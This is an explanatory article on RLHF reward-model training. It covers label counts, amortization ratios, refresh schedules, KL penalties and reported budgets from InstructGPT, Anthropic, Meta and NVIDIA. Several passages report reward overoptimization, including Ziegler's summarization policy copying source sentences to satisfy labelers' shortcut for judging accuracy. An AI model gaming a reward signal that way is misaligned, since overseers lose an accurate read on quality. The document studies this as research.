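# Oversight Labels and Policy Updates in Reward-Model Training: Budgets, Refresh Schedules and the Ratio Between Them

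## How a reward model stands in for the overseer

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models towards goals that people can recognise in a response but cannot write down as a formula. In reinforcement learning, the system being trained, called the policy, produces an output and receives a score, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring outputs more likely. A chess program can be scored by the result of the game, but scoring a summary of a news article requires someone's judgement. The person or AI system that makes this judgement is called the overseer, and each judgement used in training is called a label.

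Training needs far more scores than an overseer can supply. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI drew 2 million samples from a language model in each of their main training runs. At an assumed one minute per sample, a person would need over 33,000 hours, or about sixteen years of full-time work, to read and score the samples from a single run. The researchers instead collected 5,000 labels for their simplest tasks and 60,000 for summarization, trained a second neural network, called a reward model, to predict the labelers' choices, and used it to score the 2 million samples.

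Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, had taken the same approach with simulated robots and Atari games, where an agent can need thousands of hours of play. They judged direct human scoring "prohibitively expensive" at that scale. Contractors instead watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and chose the better clip in 3 to 5 seconds on average. The agent learned most of the tasks with between 30 minutes and 5 hours of this work, which covered less than 1% of what it did.

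### The three steps

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) describe the procedure in three steps in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. They trained models to summarize Reddit posts, starting with a policy that had already learned to imitate human-written summaries.

In the first step, overseers compare responses. The researchers sampled several summaries of each post, some from the current policy and some from other sources, and sent them in pairs to hired labelers, who picked the better one. Such comparisons are the most common form of label. Christiano and colleagues had found that people compare two items more consistently than they grade single ones. Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, that it is also much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. Some developers collect more information per prompt by showing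 labelers more than two responses. Ziegler and colleagues showed four at once and asked for the best. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) had labelers rank four to nine responses to the same prompt. A ranking of nine contains up to 36 comparisons.

The second step is to fit the reward model. Researchers copy a language model, replace the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number, and adjust the copy until its numbers match the labelers' choices as closely as possible.

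In the third step, the policy trains on the reward model's scores. It writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores the whole response, and the proximal policy optimization (PPO) algorithm changes the policy's parameters in small steps to make high-scoring responses more likely. Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 prompts in this step, all without human labels. Researchers can then send responses from the improved policy to labelers and repeat the process. Each cycle is called a round.

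Overseers spend time on training only in the first step, since the other two steps run on computing power. Stiennon and colleagues report thousands of labeler hours for their comparisons, and about 320 GPU-days (a GPU-day is one graphics processor running for one day) for the reinforcement learning of their larger model. Once the reward model exists, producing another million scores takes processor time but no human attention. Overseers also check the result at the end. In Ziegler's evaluations, three labelers judged each of 1,024 test items for every pair of models compared. The first step also takes researchers' time, because they have to write the instructions, answer the labelers' questions and monitor how well the labelers agree.

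Current models go through a longer training process. Lambert's *Training Overview*, another chapter of the same book, describes 2026 pipelines with many rounds of training, where some rewards come from a program that checks the answer, for example in mathematics. These rewards need neither a reward model nor a label for the response. Reward models are still used for qualities that no program can check, and the published recipe for DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, ends with a stage that uses both kinds of reward. The developers of the leading models have not released full details of their training, so outsiders cannot tell how much of it depends on reward models.

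### From choices to scores

Labelers supply choices and the policy needs scores, so the second step requires a rule that connects the two. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the score difference. Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A difference of 1 gives 1 / (1 + 0.368), or about 73%, so an overseer should prefer A to B in about 73 cases out of 100. A difference of 2 gives 88%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare the rule to the Elo ratings of chess players, in which the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

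Training fits the reward model to each label by reducing a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the overseer's choice. Suppose the reward model scores A one point above B. If the overseer also chose A, the loss is 0.31 and training pushes the two scores slightly further apart. If the overseer chose B, the loss is 1.31 and training pushes the scores back together nearly three times as hard.

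The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing, and a single score means little by itself. Developers set the zero by convention. Stiennon and colleagues shifted the scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged 0. When overseers split evenly over a pair, a well-fitted reward model gives the two responses nearly the same score. The formula doesn't account for the mistakes people make even when the better option is obvious, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time. Under that assumption, a difference of 1 gives the higher-scoring response about a 71% chance of being preferred instead of 73%, and no difference, however large, gives it more than a 95% chance.

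How well a reward model can predict people's choices depends on how often people agree. Ouyang and colleagues found that their labelers agreed about 73% of the time. They then split the labelers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of labelers in their training groups with 72% accuracy and those of the group left out with 70%. So, at least on responses much like those in its training data, a reward model predicts one labeler's choice about as well as a second labeler would.

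### How far the policy has moved

The reward model learned from comparisons of responses that earlier policies wrote, and reinforcement learning makes the policy's responses drift away from those. Researchers usually measure the drift by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each response sampled from the trained policy, they divide its probability under the trained policy by its probability under the starting policy and take the logarithm, then average the results over many responses. The divergence is zero if the two policies are identical, and it grows as the trained policy comes to write things that the starting policy would rarely have written.

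With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Ziegler and colleagues let their policy for cheerful story continuations move 10 nats from the original model, which made a typical continuation e^10, or about 22,000, times likelier than before. The continuations were 24 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one), so the factor was about 1.5 per token. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) applies a formula for this distance to best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes n responses and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. By that formula, picking the best of 1,000 responses moves the output about 6 nats from the original model, and picking the best of 60,000 moves it about 10.

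To limit the drift, developers subtract a KL penalty from the score:

reward = r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

Here x is the prompt, y the response, π the policy under training and π₀ the starting policy. The coefficient β sets how strongly the policy is penalized for moving away from π₀. Ouyang and colleagues used β = 0.02. With that value, a response that has become 22,000 times more likely loses 0.2 points, which on the Bradley–Terry scale is the difference between even odds and a 55% preference. The change is worthwhile only if the reward model scores the new response at least 0.2 points higher, so the penalty is mild.

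Stiennon and colleagues use the penalty to stop the policy from collapsing onto a single way of answering and to keep its outputs close to those the reward model saw in training. Ziegler and colleagues also needed the penalty to keep the text coherent, because their labelers judged only the style of a continuation. They found that runs with the same β could end at quite different distances, which makes runs hard to compare, so in some experiments they fixed a target distance and adjusted β during training to reach it.

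KL divergence is a rough measure of how much a policy has been optimized. A policy can change in ways that have nothing to do with the score and still show a large divergence, and Gao and colleagues warn that a very small, well-aimed change could alter behaviour substantially while adding little KL. They also found that reinforcement learning produces far more KL than best-of-n sampling for the same amount of optimization. KL divergence is therefore a fair way to compare runs of one training method, but not to compare two methods.

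### Simulated overseers

If the policy trains too long on the same reward model, the score keeps rising while quality, as judged by the overseer, stalls or falls. This is called overoptimization. To find where it begins, researchers must measure true quality at many points in many runs. Gao and colleagues explain that this is hard to do with people because an accurate preference rate takes many labels, the effects are often small, and fitting a curve takes many measurements.

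"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" uses a model in place of human overseers. This model, called the gold reward model, was a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT work. It labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the one it scored higher. The researchers trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels and optimized policies against them. They then used the gold model to measure how good the policies had really become, which took some computation instead of days of labeling. The set-up also let them test the KL penalty. In their runs, the penalty brought no measurable gain in gold score at a given distance from the starting policy, and had much the same effect as stopping training earlier. They caution that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

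Earlier work also replaced human labelers with automated ones. In their game and robotics experiments, Christiano and colleagues used an oracle that always preferred the clip with the higher true score, and Ziegler and colleagues used a classifier of Amazon reviews as a mock labeler. The experiments in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) still rely mostly on a gold reward model, with one test repeated on labels from GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI language model. That test is a useful check on the gold model, though it involves no people.

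Christiano and colleagues compared human labels with simulated ones from an oracle. On the robot tasks, a human label was worth between half as much as an oracle label and the same amount. On most Atari games, human labels did about as well as 40% fewer oracle labels, and the researchers suspected this was due to mistakes, inconsistency between contractors and the uneven pace at which they worked. On one robot task, however, people did better than the oracle, apparently because the researchers had asked them to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, which turned out to be a helpful hint. A label count from a gold-model experiment is therefore best treated as a rough guide to how many labels humans would need to supply.

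A deeper limit of simulated experiments is that the gold score defines quality, so the simulated overseer cannot be wrong as a person can. Ziegler's summarization policy, trained on 60,000 human labels, learned to copy whole sentences from the source, and labelers preferred its output to human-written summaries of Reddit posts 96% of the time. The researchers doubted that the summaries were that good. They suspected that labelers were using copied text as a quick check for accuracy and that the policy had learned to satisfy that check. Gao and colleagues say the main thing their method leaves out is this gap between what labelers choose and what people want. A gold reward model can show how a policy drifts away from its labels but not whether the labels were right, and collecting more labels of the same kind would not solve that problem.

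### Coverage and age

RLHF saves overseer time by reusing each label, and two quantities describe that reuse. The amortization ratio is the number of policy samples the reward model scores for each label it was trained on. A label's age is how far the policy has moved from the version that wrote the responses the overseers compared. A developer can change the labels' age a great deal while keeping the ratio the same, by collecting the same number of labels in several batches during training instead of all at the start.

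Lambert advises collecting labels on responses from a recent version of the model, because different models write in different ways. Data companies tend to deliver labels in weekly batches, over about six weeks in a typical contract, and the model may change in the meantime. In Ziegler and colleagues' online runs, labelers kept judging new samples from the current policy, and the researchers retrained the reward model 19 times. In their offline runs, labelers judged only samples from the starting model, so by the end the reward model was scoring a policy that had trained on almost 2 million samples without any labeler judging its output.

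## How to count policy samples and updates per label

Putting numbers on coverage and age takes three counts. N is the number of labels that trained the reward model, M is the number of policy samples the reward model scored, and U is the number of updates to the policy's parameters. Papers often report M as a number of "episodes". In RLHF for language models, as Lambert explains, one episode is one prompt with one complete response, so episodes and policy samples are the same thing. Dividing by N gives the amortization ratio and a second measure, updates per label:

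amortization ratio = M / N

updates per label = U / N

A developer who collects 10,000 comparisons and then uses the reward model to score 500,000 responses has an amortization ratio of 50. Neither ratio depends on when the overseers provided the labels. The refresh interval measures that timing as the number of policy samples, or of updates, between one collection of fresh labels and the next. If nobody labels anything after policy training begins, the refresh interval is the whole run.

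M and U often grow together, but a developer can change one without the other. PPO splits each batch of scored responses into minibatches and changes the parameters once per minibatch. It can go through the same batch several times, reusing the same responses and the same scores. With b responses in a minibatch and E passes over each batch,

U = M × E / b

Suppose the reward model has learned from 100,000 labels and scores 1,000,000 responses. With minibatches of 100 and a single pass, the policy gets 10,000 updates. Four passes give it 40,000 updates with no extra labels or reward-model scoring. Minibatches of 400 and a single pass give it only 2,500. The amortization ratio is 10 in all three cases, but the updates per label range from 0.025 to 0.4. Some papers also count one update per batch instead of one per minibatch, which can change U severalfold.

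The amortization ratio measures how much reading the reward model has taken over from the overseers. Updates per label are a better measure of how hard training has pushed the policy based on each label, but they count all updates equally, even though an update at a high learning rate moves the policy further than one at a low rate. This is a reason to measure policy drift by KL divergence and to use U only as a rough guide.

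### What counts as one label

N causes the most confusion of the three counts, because some people count rankings and others count pairs. A ranking of k responses contains k(k−1)/2 pairs, which is 6 for four responses and 36 for nine. Two people describing the same project of nine-response rankings can therefore give values of N that differ by a factor of 36. A labeler who only picks the best of four responses, as in Ziegler and colleagues' work, settles three of the six pairs, because the choice leaves the other three responses unordered.

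The pairs in a ranking are not independent. If a labeler ranks A above B and B above C, then A must rank above C, so that third pair adds no information. With well-chosen pairwise comparisons, a labeler can sort nine responses in at most 19 comparisons, which determine the order of all 36 pairs. Those 19 comparisons all involve responses to a single prompt, so a reward model learns much less from them than from 19 comparisons spread over 19 prompts.

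When Ouyang and colleagues trained the InstructGPT reward model, they first shuffled all the pairs together, and a single pass through them was enough to overfit the model, so it predicted new labels worse. They attribute this to the "very correlated" pairs, since each of the k responses to a prompt could take part in as many as k−1 separate gradient updates. They solved the problem by processing all the pairs from one prompt together. The model then had to read each response only once, and its accuracy on held-out rankings improved a great deal. A batch of 64 prompts could hold up to 2,304 pairs, yet they described the batch size as 64. The ranked prompt was the better unit for training the reward model, even though a ranking of nine contains more information than a ranking of four.

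The number of prompts understates M, because the policy usually writes several responses to each prompt over a run. The reward model can also score responses that never lead to an update. In best-of-n selection with 500 prompts and n set at 1,000, the reward model scores 500,000 responses while U stays at zero. Ouyang and colleagues used selection on a smaller scale. When they trained comparison models on public datasets, they kept the version with the highest reward-model score. Two of the researchers also spent an hour each looking for an introductory text that would make the original GPT-3 follow instructions, and the team used reward-model scores to choose the text. Selection like this still favours whatever the reward model overrates, so a developer can optimise heavily against a set of labels while updates per label stay at zero.

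### The InstructGPT numbers

The InstructGPT paper and its appendix report enough to work through a real example. The models date from 2022, and post-training has since become much longer and more varied, so the result is historical and of limited use for understanding current practice.

The labelers ranked responses to 33,207 training prompts, of which 6,623 were written by contractors and 26,584 came from OpenAI customers. Each prompt had between four and nine responses, but Ouyang and colleagues do not say how many prompts had each number. There would be 199,242 pairs if every prompt had four responses and 1,195,452 if every prompt had nine. The true number is below the upper figure, and the researchers also discarded ties, which the labeling interface encouraged for responses of similar quality. They say the pairs outnumbered the prompts by an order of magnitude. A factor of exactly ten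 would mean about 332,000 pairs, which is what ranking five responses per prompt would produce.

The researchers used 31,144 customer prompts for reinforcement learning and trained each policy for 256,000 episodes, so the policy answered each prompt about eight times. Each batch held 512 responses, which makes 500 batches. The algorithm made one pass over each batch in eight minibatches of 64, for a total of 4,000 updates.

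| What counts as one label | Number of labels (N) | Policy samples per label (M/N) | Updates per label (U/N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ranked prompt | 33,207 | 7.7 | 0.12 |
| One pair, if every ranking had four responses | 199,242 | 1.3 | 0.02 |
| One pair, at ten pairs per prompt | about 332,000 | 0.8 | 0.012 |
| One pair, if every ranking had nine responses | 1,195,452 | 0.2 | 0.003 |

The reward model scored nearly eight samples per label if each ranked prompt counts as one label. If each pair counts as a label, the ratio is close to one and may well be lower. The human labelers ranked between about 133,000 and 299,000 responses and each policy wrote 256,000, so the labelers read about as many responses as a policy produced in its whole training run.

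The prompt counts alone give a ratio of 0.94, which is misleading because it leaves out the eight responses per prompt. A reader could make the same mistake with the rounded version of this recipe in Lambert's textbook, which uses roughly 100,000 prompts for the reward model and roughly 100,000 more for reinforcement learning.

The ratio also depends on which rankings and which policies are counted. The labelers ranked another 17,887 prompts that the researchers held back to check the reward model. Those rankings took labeler time but weren't used for training, and including them lowers the ratio from 7.7 samples per ranked prompt to 5.0. The researchers also trained policies of three sizes (1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters) against the same reward model. Three runs of 256,000 episodes make 768,000 samples, or 23 per ranked prompt when the held-back prompts are excluded.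 Neither figure is an error, since the first compares one policy's samples with all the rankings and the second compares all three policies' samples with only the rankings used for training.

The figure of 23 is suited to measuring how much policy training the labels supported, because three policies shared the labeling cost. The figure of 7.7 is more relevant to overoptimization, because each policy trains only on its own samples.

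The labels account for only part of what each of the 4,000 updates did in the version released as InstructGPT. The researchers mixed text from GPT-3's original training data into every update to stop the model from losing skills such as reading comprehension. They used eight times as many of these passages as episodes, and the reward model scored none of them.

### Do samples far outnumber labels?

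Descriptions of RLHF often give the impression that a few labels support an enormous number of samples. This impression goes back at least to Christiano and colleagues, who reported that people gave feedback on less than 1% of what their agents did, and that a learned reward model cut the human interaction needed by "roughly 3 orders of magnitude". The details of their Atari experiments show how they could get such numbers.

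Each Atari run used 5,500 comparisons and lasted 50 million timesteps, and the reward model scored every timestep, which is about 9,100 scores per comparison. The contractors compared clips of 25 timesteps, though, and the run contains 2 million clips of that length, or 364 per comparison. Each comparison involved two clips, so people watched at most 275,000 timesteps. That is 0.55% of the run, consistent with the claim of less than 1%, and the ratio of total to watched timesteps is 182. The same experiment therefore gives a ratio of 182, 364 or 9,100 depending on the unit, and "3 orders of magnitude" is a fair summary of that range.

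All three are far above the InstructGPT figures, and the gap in updates per label is even wider. The Atari agent played 16 copies of the game in parallel and updated its policy after every five steps in each copy, or once per 80 timesteps. It therefore made 625,000 updates, or 114 per comparison, while InstructGPT made 0.12 per ranked prompt.

The difference comes mostly from the starting point. The Atari agents began with random play and needed the equivalent of more than 900 hours of it to play well. InstructGPT's policies had already been pretrained on a huge body of text and fine-tuned on human demonstrations, so they had much less left to learn through reinforcement learning. Starting from a language model doesn't guarantee a low ratio, though. Ziegler and colleagues scored 2 million samples with reward models trained on between 5,000 and 60,000 labels, which gives ratios between 33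 and 400.

So the common claim is true of game-playing agents and some language-model runs, but it fails for InstructGPT if every pair counts as a label. A similar claim, that labels are scarce compared with everything a model could write, holds up better and doesn't depend on the number of policy samples. In *RLHF Deciphered*, Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) argue that an accurate reward model would need an impractical amount of feedback, and that with the limited feedback available it gives wrong scores to inputs it did not see in training. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, as in Meta's LLaMA models, there are about 10^45 possible ten-token replies. A ratio near one therefore doesn't prove good coverage. The InstructGPT labelers may have read as many responses as the policy wrote, but they were different responses, and most came from earlier models.

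The reward model also reuses labels during its own training, and neither ratio counts this reuse. In the Atari experiments, it processed about one label for every ten timesteps, or some 5 million in a run. With 5,500 labels, it processed each one about 900 times on average. The InstructGPT reward model went through its rankings only once because more passes quickly led to overfitting.

### The same ratio with a different refresh interval

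Two hypothetical training pipelines each have a budget of 100,000 labels and 1,000,000 policy samples. In the first, Upfront, the developers collect all the labels before policy training starts. In the second, Rounds, they work in ten equal rounds. In each round, they collect 10,000 labels on responses from the current policy, retrain the reward model on all the labels so far, and train the policy on 100,000 samples.

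Upfront and Rounds both have an amortization ratio of 10. With batches of 500 samples and one update per batch, both policies also get 2,000 updates, or 0.02 per label. But the refresh interval is 1,000,000 samples in Upfront and 100,000 in Rounds. When the Upfront policy writes its last response, it has produced 1,000,000 samples since the overseers last saw its responses. In Rounds this gap is never more than 100,000 samples, and it averages 50,000, compared with 500,000 in Upfront.

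Rounds scores its first 100,000 samples with a reward model trained on only 10,000 labels, while every score in Upfront draws on all 100,000. Over the whole run, scores in Rounds draw on an average of 55,000 labels. By choosing Rounds, the developers give up a larger set of older labels for a smaller set of newer ones, and the amortization ratio doesn't reflect this tradeoff.

The refresh interval can also stay fixed while the ratio changes. If the developers of Rounds collected only 1,000 labels each time, they would still refresh every 100,000 samples, but the ratio would rise from 10 to 100. The example assumes that the policy continues from where the last round left it, but some developers restart from the original policy each round and train it against the newest reward model. The final policy in Rounds would then have trained on only 100,000 samples, scored by a reward model trained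 on 100,000 labels, for a ratio of one in that last round.

Real schedules are less regular. In the Atari experiments, Christiano and colleagues collected 500 comparisons of random play before training began, then asked for new ones at a falling rate. By their formula, labels arrived about a tenth as often at the end of a run as at the start, so the refresh interval grew roughly tenfold. They wanted a decent reward model early on and enough later labels for it to keep up with the new situations the policy reached as it improved. They trained the reward model on only the latest 3,000 labels so that the new ones would carry enough weight. The refresh interval can be as short as a single batch, as in the continuous labeling that Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) tested at Google DeepMind in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*.

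InstructGPT's final reinforcement learning run used one fixed reward model to score every sample, so the refresh interval was the entire run of 256,000 samples, or 4,000 updates. The interval over the whole project is harder to determine. Ouyang and colleagues say that most of their comparisons involved responses from models trained only on demonstrations and some involved responses from policies already trained with PPO, but they don't report how many came from each or how many times they collected more.

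## Label budgets and labeling rounds that developers have reported

Other developers' reports have gaps like those in the InstructGPT paper. The fullest accounts come from projects at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta between 2019 and 2023. In those years, label budgets grew from a few thousand comparisons to more than a million. OpenAI's researchers replaced continuous labeling with large batches, and Anthropic and Meta then settled on a roughly weekly schedule.

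### From continuous labeling to batches

Ziegler and colleagues built their online runs so that labeling kept pace with reinforcement learning. Before the policy could write its n-th sample, the labelers had to have delivered l(n) labels:

l(n) = N₀ + (N − N₀) × (1 − (1 − n/M)²)

Here N₀ is the number of labels available before policy training began, N is the total number of labels for the run, and M is the number of samples in the run, 2 million. The labelers worked through Scale AI, a company that sells labeled data. If they fell behind the formula, policy training paused until they caught up. Halfway through the run, they had to have supplied 75% of the remaining N − N₀ labels.

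The researchers retrained the reward model at evenly spaced label counts, so the retrainings grew further apart as labeling slowed. By the formula, the policy generated about 50,000 samples before the first retraining and, near the end, about 450,000 against a single version of the reward model.

Online labeling produced the best summaries in these experiments, but Ziegler and colleagues planned to drop it. Labeling, reward-model training and policy training all ran at once, so a bug in any of them broke the whole process, and the researchers often had to switch back to offline training to find it. Checking the labelers was even harder, because by the time Scale AI had identified a poor labeler, the reward model might already have learned from that person's answers. The researchers blame this difficulty for their failure to notice that labelers were rewarding copied sentences.

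The researchers sent 5% of the questions to five different labelers to measure agreement and counted every answer, so 60,000 labels cover about 50,000 different questions. The counts leave out the test questions that Scale AI used to screen its workers and the answers of workers who failed the screening. The researchers say that for a short training run, this screening can easily take more labels than the training itself.

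One proposal falls between offline and online labeling. Developers would collect a batch of labels, train the reward model on it, freeze the model while the policy trains, and then collect the next batch on the new policy's responses. Labelers can take much longer over a batch than over a live queue, which leaves time to check their work.

Stiennon and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the earlier project, switched to collecting labels in batches the following year. They hired labelers through Upwork and two labeling companies, Scale and Lionbridge. They trained four generations of reward model, each on all the labels collected so far. Adding up their itemised counts gives 10,790 comparisons for the first generation, then 41,914, 47,145 and 64,709. The dataset they released is slightly larger, at 64,832. The reward model scored 1 million samples in each main policy run, or about 15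 per comparison.

Much of the final label set was old by then. About 54% of the comparisons involved only human-written summaries and the output of two early models trained by imitation. About 23% involved at least one summary from a policy trained with PPO. None involved the final policies, because those were trained against the finished reward model. The researchers say they had no systematic plan for choosing which policies to sample from, and that a simpler procedure would probably have worked as well.

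When labeling is spread over many batches, the labelers may change along with the policy, because new people join and experienced ones may slowly shift their standards. To check for this, Stiennon and colleagues had labelers compare a baseline model's summaries with human-written ones in most batches. The share of labelers who preferred the baseline stayed roughly constant, so a change in a later policy's results probably reflected a change in the policy. This check uses up labels, but a project with several rounds has no other easy way to distinguish changes in the labelers from changes in the policy.

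### Retraining every week

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, report that Anthropic began retraining its models on fresh labels about once a week. Crowdworkers talked with a model and chose between two possible replies at each turn. A conversation typically produced about four comparisons, so the project's roughly 162,000 comparisons came from around 40,000 conversations.

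The first 86,000 comparisons involved a language model that had not yet gone through RLHF. In 44,000 of them, the crowdworkers asked for help and picked the more helpful reply. In the other 42,000, they tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful reply. The researchers then used best-of-n selection, usually with 16 replies and an early reward model, to choose what the crowdworkers saw. This added 52,000 helpfulness comparisons and 2,000 from attempts to provoke the model. Finally, the crowdworkers compared replies from policies trained with RLHF, which the researchers replaced about once a week for about five weeks. This added 22,000 comparisons, or roughly 4,400 a week.

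Bai and colleagues adopted the weekly schedule because their reward model predicted people's choices well over the ordinary range of replies but became less accurate as scores rose. They attributed this to a lack of labels on very good replies. A policy trained to score highly produces replies in that range, so they used their best policy to collect the next set of comparisons. They then mixed the new labels with the old, trained a new reward model, and trained a new policy against it. They call this "online" training, but it is closer to the periodic RLHF that Ziegler and colleagues had recommended, because each cycle trained a new policy instead of continuing the old one.

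Reinforcement learning narrows the range of a policy's replies, so labels collected on a single policy may compare very similar replies. Bai and colleagues deployed several policies at once, taken from different weeks and different points in training. This made the replies more varied and let them use the crowdworkers' choices to test which policy was better.

Newer comparisons were also harder to predict. The final reward model agreed with the crowdworkers on 74% of held-out comparisons from the original model, 70% of those from best-of-n selection and 67% of those from the weekly policies. Differences between replies become harder to judge as the replies improve, so a label on a recent policy can be both more relevant and noisier than one on an older policy.

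The weekly phase covered only helpfulness. Crowdworkers no longer tried to provoke harmful replies, so the labels on harmful requests came almost entirely from conversations with the original model. In those conversations, the crowdworkers had picked the worse reply each time, which steered the conversations towards bad answers and gave the reward model little guidance on what an excellent reply to a harmful request looks like. Bai and colleagues recommend that other developers ask for the better reply instead.

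The workforce also changed during the project, and the researchers think its judgement probably improved. At one stage roughly 20 people produced about 80% of the data, and crowdworkers agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time. The changes in the workforce make it hard to tell how much of the improvement over those weeks came from retraining on fresh labels. In the researchers' controlled comparison with equal numbers of labels, the mixture that contained fresh ones did better.

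Meta collected labels on a similar schedule. *Llama 2* (2023) reports more than 1 million comparisons in 14 weekly batches, an average of over 70,000 a week, which is about 16 times the weekly rate of Anthropic's last phase. Meta held out 1,000 comparisons from each batch for testing and trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety.

Meta trained five successive versions of the policy, one for roughly every three batches of labels. It trained the early versions with rejection sampling, which is best-of-n selection followed by training on the winning responses, and later added PPO as a further step. The PPO runs lasted 200 to 400 iterations at about 330 seconds each for the largest model, or 18 to 37 hours in total. Each new batch of labels took a week.

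Meta's researchers also used the next batch of labels to check their latest model. They sampled responses to new prompts from both that model and its predecessor, so comparing the two required no extra labeling.

These large budgets produced fairly modest gains in the reward model's accuracy. Stiennon and colleagues found that doubling the number of labels raised accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points. Bai and colleagues fitted a formula to their helpfulness data that gives about 1 point per doubling, if its logarithm is the natural one. At that rate, a gain of 5 points takes about 32 times as many labels. Meta's researchers found that accuracy was still rising with each batch and thought more labels could improve it further. They regarded the reward model's accuracy as one of the most important indicators of the final chat model's quality, so even small gains were a reason to keep collecting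 labels.

### How a labeling contract works

Weekly batches also suit labeling vendors. A developer can recruit its own labelers, as Anthropic did, or buy labels from a vendor. Lambert describes buying from a vendor in detail, using the example of a six-week contract worth about $500,000, which he considers small.

Before labeling begins, the developer has to find a vendor with people available, which can be difficult for a newcomer because vendors favour large budgets and well-known customers. The two sides then agree on long written instructions that set priorities and cover unusual cases. The vendor schedules its workforce weeks or months ahead, and labelers in high-demand areas such as mathematics and programming have to be booked weeks in advance. A developer who decides it would be better to wait for the next version of the model cannot always postpone the work.

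Once labeling begins, the vendor delivers a batch each week. In the first weeks, the developer trains on the batches, finds where the labelers misunderstood the instructions or the instructions were wrong, and sends corrections. Lambert expects the developer to discard a larger share of these early batches than of later ones because of quality problems. By the fourth or fifth week, the labels should be visibly improving the model. Weekly delivery gives the two sides several chances to fix problems within one contract.

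The schedule works only if the developer has its training code, tests and plan for the data ready before the first delivery, so that it can use each batch immediately. Otherwise, the developer has no results to send back to the vendor, and the labelers keep judging responses from a model that the developer no longer trusts. Lambert says a first-time team may reach the last weeks without any meaningful gain and still have to take the remaining batches. Some vendors have also failed to deliver what they had agreed until the customer threatened legal or financial action.

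A six-week contract can easily outlast a version of the model, and the labels already delivered then lose some of their value.

Suppose a developer orders 60,000 comparisons in six equal batches. It discards half of the first two batches, and after the third it replaces the model whose outputs are being compared. This leaves 50,000 usable labels, 20,000 for the old model's outputs and 30,000 for the new one's. If the policy then generates 500,000 samples, the ratio is about 8 samples per label purchased, 10 per usable label and about 17 per usable label for the current model. A published budget could be any of these three counts, and developers rarely say which one they mean.

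Lambert thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on preference data that never reached a final model. He treats this as a normal cost of the work and a reason to plan for several rounds of trial and error.

### What developers do with older labels

Developers of language models tend to keep labels on outputs from models they have since replaced, as Stiennon, Bai and their colleagues did. Christiano and colleagues could drop older comparisons in their Atari experiments because an agent that starts with random play soon stops playing that way. A language model changes much less during RLHF, and an old comparison between a clear answer and a confusing one is still useful for training the reward model.

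Meta's researchers trained their helpfulness reward model on all of Meta's own helpfulness comparisons, plus an equal amount drawn from Meta's safety data and public datasets. They had considered using only comparisons of their own model's responses, but they kept the public data because it did no harm in their experiments. They thought it might also make weaknesses in the reward model harder for the policy to exploit.

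*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), on Meta's next generation of models, describes six rounds, each with new preference data. Meta trained the reward model on all the comparisons available at the time. It trained the policy on only the latest batches, using direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts a language model directly on compared responses without a reward model. This division makes sense because a reward model has to judge many kinds of response, so older comparisons still help it, while DPO is most useful when the responses resemble what the policy now writes.

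Meta also started collecting human annotations before the main model was ready. It branched off copies of the unfinished model and trained one mainly on code and another mainly on languages other than English. It used the multilingual copy to collect annotations until the main model finished pretraining, and the code copy to collect them for programming tasks throughout the later rounds. The annotators judged or corrected the output of models closely related to the final one. This is one way to handle a vendor's calendar that doesn't match the training schedule.

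Meta's researchers considered it largely impractical to have annotators read documents tens of thousands of tokens long, so they relied mainly on synthetic data to teach the model to handle long inputs. They used only short inputs in DPO and saw no loss in performance on long ones, as long as the earlier training on synthetic examples had gone well.

### Label sets published since 2023

Meta did not publish a total label count for Llama 3. The best-documented human labels of recent years come from NVIDIA, which has released a series of label sets for anyone to use.

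For *HelpSteer* (2023), about 200 annotators in the United States, working through Scale AI, rated 37,120 responses. A 43-billion-parameter model wrote four responses to each prompt, and the annotators scored each response separately for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. NVIDIA's researchers preferred ratings to comparisons because the work of rating grows in proportion to the number of responses, while the number of possible comparisons grows with the square of that number. At least two people reviewed each annotation, so the count of 37,120 understates the human work.

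Ratings can change in meaning when a project runs for several rounds. Ziegler and colleagues tried scores from 1 to 10 before they settled on comparisons, and found that the scores drifted during training as the labelers got used to the changing policy. The guidelines for *HelpSteer2* (2024) define each grade from 0 to 4 in words, which may help to keep the scale steady. A response gets a 4 for helpfulness only if it fully matches the spirit of the request, and a 0 if it misses the point completely. Raters can also choose "unsure" when they cannot verify an important fact.

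*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), the newest set, contains more than 40,000 human-annotated comparisons covering general requests, science, programming and several languages. Reward models trained on it scored 82.4% on RM-Bench and 73.7% on JudgeBench, two tests of how well a model picks the better response. These scores were about 10 percentage points higher than those of earlier reward models. So a developer can train a leading reward model, at least on these tests, with fewer labels than Stiennon and colleagues collected for summarizing Reddit posts.

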